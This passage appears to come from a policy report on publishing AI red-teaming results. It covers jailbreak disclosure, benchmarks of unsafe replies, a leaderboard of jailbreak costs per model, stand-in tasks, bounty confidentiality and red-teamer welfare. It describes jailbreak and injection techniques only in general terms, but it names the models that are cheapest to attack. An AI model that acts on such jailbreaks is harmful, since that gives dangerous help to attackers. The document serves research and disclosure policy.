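A model can also give a dangerous answer without any attack. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models 264 hazardous prompts, first in plain form and then disguised by jailbreaks. The models gave unsafe replies to 11.08% of the plain prompts and 18.65% of the disguised ones. The AI judges that scored the replies tended to mark safe ones as unsafe, so both figures may be too high. But if even some of the flagged replies to plain prompts were truly unsafe, anyone could have obtained them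 just by asking. Publishing those replies could spread dangerous information even if it reveals no attack.

An attack may stop working when the developer updates the model, but accurate instructions for a chemical weapon stay dangerous. Organisers therefore need to decide separately whether to publish the attacks and whether to publish the model's answers. They should also check their marking materials for hazardous information. For FAR.AI's tests, Timm and colleagues collected a jailbroken model's answers to harmful requests and used them to write scoring guides. These guides specify the information a harmful answer should contain, so they could be hazardous even with every attack removed.

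### Four premises behind withholding an attack

The case for withholding an attack depends on four premises: the attack still works, it carries over to other models, readers couldn't easily find it themselves, and publication wouldn't speed up the fix.

The risk of publishing a jailbreak depends partly on whether it still works. Many old jailbreaks fail on current models, and Timm and colleagues expect exact copies of public prompts to be less effective because developers patch them. Developers can't patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so an attack may work on those copies indefinitely. But *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (2025) points out that attackers can also use uncensored models or retrain a model to remove its safeguards. A published jailbreak may add little to what they can already do with an open-weight model.

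Publishing an attack helps attackers more if it also works on other models, especially once the developer of the original model has fixed the problem. Organisers can test this by running the attack on other models. Dziemian and colleagues did so before releasing 95 attacks on a Qwen model, all of which had failed on every closed model tested. However, the idea behind an attack may transfer even when its exact wording doesn't, which is why Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks instead of copying them. A failed transfer test is therefore good evidence that the exact wording doesn't work on the models tested, but weaker evidence that the technique doesn't.

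Readers can often find the details of an attack easily without the paper that reports it. *Blind Compliance* (2026) reproduces the text of a jailbreak, partly because it already circulated freely and partly because the analysis depended on its wording. *ADVERSA* (2026) gave developers no advance notice because its general techniques were already well known, but it withholds the exact prompts that worked. These decisions are compatible, because a ready-made prompt can save an attacker effort even when the idea behind it is familiar.

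Describing a method but withholding the prompts may not be enough to prevent misuse either. *Jailbreak Foundry* presents a system that turned published descriptions into working attacks, and its impact statement acknowledges that the system could also make misuse easier. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports a test of how much the paper itself revealed. Experienced engineers tried to build the attack from the public version, which left out some details, and the researchers concluded that doing so would take substantial further research. Few others seem to have run such a test, and its result will become outdated as AI coding tools improve.

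*Publication wouldn't speed up the fix.* Developers sometimes respond well to private reports. The *Boundary Point* researchers told two AI companies about their attack at least six weeks before publication, and both companies reproduced it and began work on defences. Other developers may not respond at all. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes a universal jailbreak that Barton-Cooper reported to SpaceXAI in October 2025. He included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon and received only an automated reply.

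Public pressure might have produced a faster response, but publishing the attack would also have given it to more people. If five criminals know a jailbreak and the company takes 60 days to fix it after a private report, the exposure is 300 criminal-days. If publication raises the number of criminals to 500 but shortens the repair to ten days, the exposure is 5,000 criminal-days. Publication would reduce the exposure only if the company would otherwise have taken more than 1,000 days to fix the flaw. A researcher can also keep the attack secret and say publicly that the company ignored a report, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave did.

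An argument for publication can also stop applying as models become more capable. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* argued for exposing weaknesses while language models weren't yet capable enough to do extreme harm on their own. By July 2026, Timm and colleagues described frontier models as highly capable in biology and cybersecurity. Because nobody can withdraw an attack once it is published, Maple and colleagues judged their material by the worst harm it could realistically cause rather than the typical harm. This is a strong reason for caution when publishing findings about weapons, but not when publishing a jailbreak that reveals film endings.

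### The case against secrecy

Outsiders can't check evidence they aren't allowed to inspect. Even an honest summary can hide that the judge was lenient, that a few people submitted most of the attacks, or that hundreds of the attacks were rewordings of one trick. When the developer controls the evidence, secrecy also protects the developer from embarrassment.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that developers have good reason to play down jailbreaks. Developers advertise that their models withstand outside testing, and they often grade reports against unpublished rubrics. A written record of a known danger could also help someone sue them. These incentives are real, though both writers have a stake in the matter. Barton-Cooper is a researcher whose report went unanswered, and Gleave heads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers.

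If a company keeps a flaw secret after fixing it, the secrecy may be protecting its reputation rather than its users. The company may still have good reason to withhold the exact prompt, which could work on other models, and the answers, which could be dangerous. But customers and regulators could learn a great deal from knowing that the jailbreak existed, what kind of harm it exposed and how long the repair took, and these facts would give attackers almost no help.

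Publishing findings can also improve later reports. McGregor and colleagues found that many participants at DEF CON in 2024 didn't know what an acceptable flaw report looked like. They suggest a public list of successful reports, and ultimately a database like the one the US government keeps for software vulnerabilities. Participants would have examples to follow, and organisers would spend less time explaining the rules and sorting out duplicates.

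Even harmless test prompts can be worth keeping secret, because developers can train on published ones, which raises their models' scores without making the models safer in general. Maple and colleagues give this as a reason for hiding their attacks. That reason justifies keeping a test secret only while organisers are still using it.

### What each form of release lets outsiders verify

| Form of release | What an outsider can verify | What they must take on trust |
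|---|---|---|
| Full release | Verdicts, counts and duplicates, and whether attacks work again | That the log is complete |
| Delayed release | The same, but later; reruns need the old model | Everything until the release date |
| Expired or non-transferring attacks | Whether these examples work and the judge marked them correctly | The rest of the data |
| Access for vetted researchers | Potentially everything, for those admitted | For everyone else, the reviewers' independence and competence |
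| Hidden test set run on request | The score of a new model, and whether it is stable | Whether the tests are fair and the judge accurate |
| Summary results alone | Whether the figures are consistent | Nearly everything else |

Anthropic made an early full release of red teaming data with *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022). It published conversations between crowdworkers and its models, along with the workers' ratings of their own success. Readers who doubt a rating can check it against the conversation. Anthropic released the data because few such collections were public, but warned that somebody could use it to train a more harmful model.

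Delayed release follows the practice in software security, where the wait is typically a few months. Anthropic runs a similar programme for jailbreaks that get cybersecurity help from Claude Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, and that submitters can publish at a time coordinated with the company and tell other affected developers. Organisers could publish a hash of the withheld file at the start, so that anyone could recompute it when the file is released and confirm that nobody had changed the data.

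Attacks that no longer work, or that don't transfer to other models, are safer to share but are a biased sample. Dziemian and colleagues' 95 public attacks, for example, can't support the competition's ranking of models. The researchers partly make up for this by running their full set of 2,679 attacks on request. A developer can then find out how its model performs without seeing the attacks, but it can't tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or a badly designed scenario.

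A hidden test is more informative when paired with a public one. AILuminate, the safety benchmark that Maple and colleagues built on, has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, split between a public practice set and a private official set. If a model did much better on the practice set than on an equally difficult official set, its developer might have trained it on the public prompts.

Limiting access to vetted reviewers can provide the most scrutiny for the least risk, but only if those reviewers are independent. MLCommons, the consortium that runs the benchmark, reserves its prompts, replies and scoring records for authorised auditors. So far, auditing has included a review of the attack software by one of the consortium's own members. A reviewer with no connection to the consortium or the model developers would be more convincing.

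Inaccuracy can also be a reason to withhold results. Child-safety experts told MLCommons that separate results for each model on child sexual exploitation would help organisations that respond to such abuse. Maple and colleagues withheld those figures because they had only 24 starting prompts per type of harm and couldn't yet calculate a margin of error that included the judge's mistakes. They expect to publish them once they can.

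### Publishing a result without the method: FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026, FAR.AI turned the tests by Timm and colleagues into a public leaderboard that ranks models by the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak. The estimates were about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the leaderboard gives only a lower limit of just over $14,000 for them.

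The report describes the types of technique, how the researchers combined them and how many combinations worked, but omits the prompts. It labels some techniques only by number and prints two shortened replies without the jailbreaks that produced them. AI companies received an unredacted version before publication, and governments, safety institutes, other developers and established researchers can apply for it.

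Readers can check some of the arithmetic. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, so an attacker would need about 16 tries on average to find one. If finding one costs $58, each try costs a little under $4, before any adjustment for attacks that share techniques. The same calculation for Gemini gives about $5 per try, so the difference in total cost between the two models comes mainly from how often attacks worked.

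Without the published detail, readers also couldn't have known that the launch announcement exaggerates. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), $58 was enough to develop an attack that drew harmful information from Grok in every area tested. But the technical report requires a jailbreak to succeed in only one area, and most of the jailbreaks from random search worked in just one.

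Readers have to trust FAR.AI about whether the attacks worked. Its staff labelled 600 replies to check the AI judge, which counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Disclosing these error rates is useful, but they depend on the staff's own labels. The staff also didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the leaderboard is much better evidence about reusable attacks than about dangerous answers. The developers can check the findings on their own models and have an interest in disputing any mistakes.

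The ranking itself might help attackers choose which model to try. FAR.AI published separate costs for each area, including $24 for cyberattack help from Grok 4.5. Maple and colleagues were more cautious. For weapons of mass destruction, they expect never to publish anything more detailed than an average across all the models tested.

FAR.AI's choice seems reasonable for the models it tested. All were closed, so their developers could still fix them, and an attacker could try each one in an afternoon anyway. The announcement says anyone could find the components of some successful attacks in about 15 minutes. Public criticism may therefore improve the safeguards more than it helps criminals. This argument is weaker for the open-weight models MLCommons tested, because criticism can improve the next version but not the copies people already have.

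### Harmless stand-in tasks

Organisers can avoid dangerous answers by giving participants a harmless task with a similar structure. For example, participants can try to extract a made-up password instead of a customer's data, or get an agent to send simulated money instead of making a real payment. Participants then don't have to produce anything disturbing, and a program can often judge the result.

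This approach makes the test less realistic. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, attackers knew more than real ones usually would, and a language model simulated some of the tools. The harmful action in each scenario also resembled the agent's normal work, and the researchers left it to later studies to test how varying that resemblance changes the results. For example, an agent might follow an instruction to mark an email as read but refuse one to delete the whole inbox.

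The mismatch between a harmless stand-in question and the real one is worse when the real question is about weapons. A developer may have trained its model to refuse questions about pathogens and added a filter for biological content. A stand-in question about baking wouldn't trigger the filter, so an attack could succeed on the stand-in and fail on the real question. This can also happen if the attack makes the model less competent, because a simple stand-in may not reveal the lost competence.

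Organisers can measure the gap between results on stand-in and real requests by having a small, vetted team run some of the crowd's attacks on real dangerous requests. Suppose 40 of 100 attacks work on the stand-in and ten of those 40 also work on the real request. Counting all 40 as real successes would overstate how many of them work on the real request by a factor of four. The team should also test some of the other 60, since an attack that failed on the stand-in could still work on the real request. Organisers could publish these counts without the model's answers.

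Attacks developed on stand-in tasks can still be dangerous to publish, because a prompt that gets an agent to reveal a fake password may also get it to reveal a real one.

### Confidentiality in biology bounties

Stand-ins are least adequate for biological weapons, so developers run private bounties that use real questions. In July 2026, OpenAI made its biology bounty an ongoing programme. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) requires applicants to give their affiliation and experience, and accepted applicants to sign a nondisclosure agreement. For the preceding round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) made all prompts, replies, findings and communications confidential.

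Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote a similar rule from Anthropic's programme, which forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks outside the programme without consent, "even resolved ones". They add that both companies' terms leave it unclear whether a participant may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness. That ambiguity is hard to defend on safety grounds, because the other developer can't fix a weakness it doesn't know about.

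Some confidentiality is justified because the model's answers could help someone make a weapon, and the system may not be public yet. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, for example, describes a bounty on an unreleased system. But a ban on publishing any findings also withholds information that wouldn't help attackers, such as the number of people who tried, the hours they spent and the number of partial successes. Without those figures, the public can't tell whether a safeguard held because it was strong or because few people entered the bounty.

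Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose narrower agreements that would keep full prompts and harmful replies secret but let participants describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Participants could also inform governments and other affected developers at any time. In the longer run, an independent clearing house would receive reports, grade them by a common standard and notify every affected company at once. The CERT Coordination Center has done similar work for software since 1988, and Longpre and colleagues' reporting form can already send reports of AI flaws into its process.

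Broad confidentiality agreements also affect who takes part. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite online comments from people who objected to OpenAI's terms, including one person with relevant interests who was reluctant to sign. A bounty that nobody wins is weaker evidence if some of the best attackers refused to enter, though a few comments don't show how many experts stay away.

### Protecting participants from distress

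Red teamers can be harmed by their work even if nothing is published. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) compares them with content moderators, who review disturbing material made by others. A red teamer may have to imitate a violent racist, get the model to join in and then record how harmful the result is. Pendse and colleagues warn that this can cause moral injury, meaning guilt or shame at having acted against one's own values.

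Much of the argument rests on comparisons with other work. In one cited experiment, people gave pretend electric shocks to a virtual learner. Participants showed physical signs of stress although they knew she wasn't real. They showed some stress even when she communicated only by text, though less.

Interviews provide more direct evidence. *AURA* (2024) reports poor sleep, intrusive thoughts and constant watchfulness among people who moderated content or red teamed models, sometimes long after the work had ended. Being good at red teaming could make people feel worse about themselves because of what they had made the model produce. Some workers used prepared prompts, and one found it reassuring not to have thought them up. Prepared prompts may protect people, but organisers who rely on them lose the inventiveness they invited a crowd to provide.

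The effects on participants can also be mixed. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, studied 20 people who had experienced prejudice in South Korea because they attended universities outside Seoul. Each attended a session of two to two and a half hours that included trying to get a model to express that prejudice. They completed questionnaires on mood, self-esteem and awareness of stigma before and after the attacks. Participants used their experience of discrimination to find biased replies. They reported stress and negative thoughts about their own group, but also a sense of power from protecting others.

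Kim and colleagues warned applicants about the content and screened them for symptoms of trauma. They excluded seven people on these grounds and told them where to get counselling. This was a sensible precaution, but the results may understate the distress an unscreened crowd would experience. The screening may also have excluded some of the people who knew most about the harm.

Anthropic's 2022 project reported positive reactions, but according to its documentation, these came from a survey of people who reviewed finished conversations, not those who carried out the attacks. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) argues that researchers still know far too little about this work and its effects. Existing studies don't establish how common lasting harm is among people who attack a model for an afternoon.

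Organisers can still take inexpensive precautions, such as describing the material before people sign up, letting them avoid certain topics, and scheduling breaks. They can also pay participants for their time, because people paid only for successes lose income if they stop. Confidentiality agreements should let people discuss distressing work with a doctor or therapist. Pendse and colleagues note that secrecy can prevent moderators from getting public recognition, and red teamers under similar agreements may face the same problem.

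### Personal data, consent and credit

A long conversation with a model can reveal a lot about the person typing. For its 2022 dataset, Anthropic warned participants not to include personal details and told them that it might publish their conversations without their names. Before release, it used a filter to search the conversations for patterns such as phone numbers, addresses and passport numbers, and removed every conversation that matched, although the model had made up some of the details.

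This kind of filter can miss a story that identifies someone without any number or address, such as an account of an unusual illness in a small town. Anthropic acknowledged that some personal information might remain. Participants could contact the company with concerns, but withdrawing consent after publication has limited effect because others may already have copies.

The anonymous participant labels that make success rates easier to analyse also increase the risk of identifying participants. Suppose each conversation has a 0.5% chance of containing an identifying detail that the filter misses. Someone with 100 conversations under the same label has about a 39% chance (1 − 0.995^100) of being identified by at least one of them, and the label would then connect them to the rest. Organisers could publish the labels with the counts but remove them from the conversations, and let only vetted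 researchers see which conversations belong to which label.

Anonymity can also deprive people of credit. Some participants need public proof of their work to get a job, while others don't want an employer to find their name beside a racist conversation. *Blind Compliance* names the creator of the jailbreak it analyses because he had already taken credit for it in public. Organisers can ask each participant to choose between a real name, a pseudonym and no name. If an attack has to stay secret, a dated record of the submission can still show who found it first.
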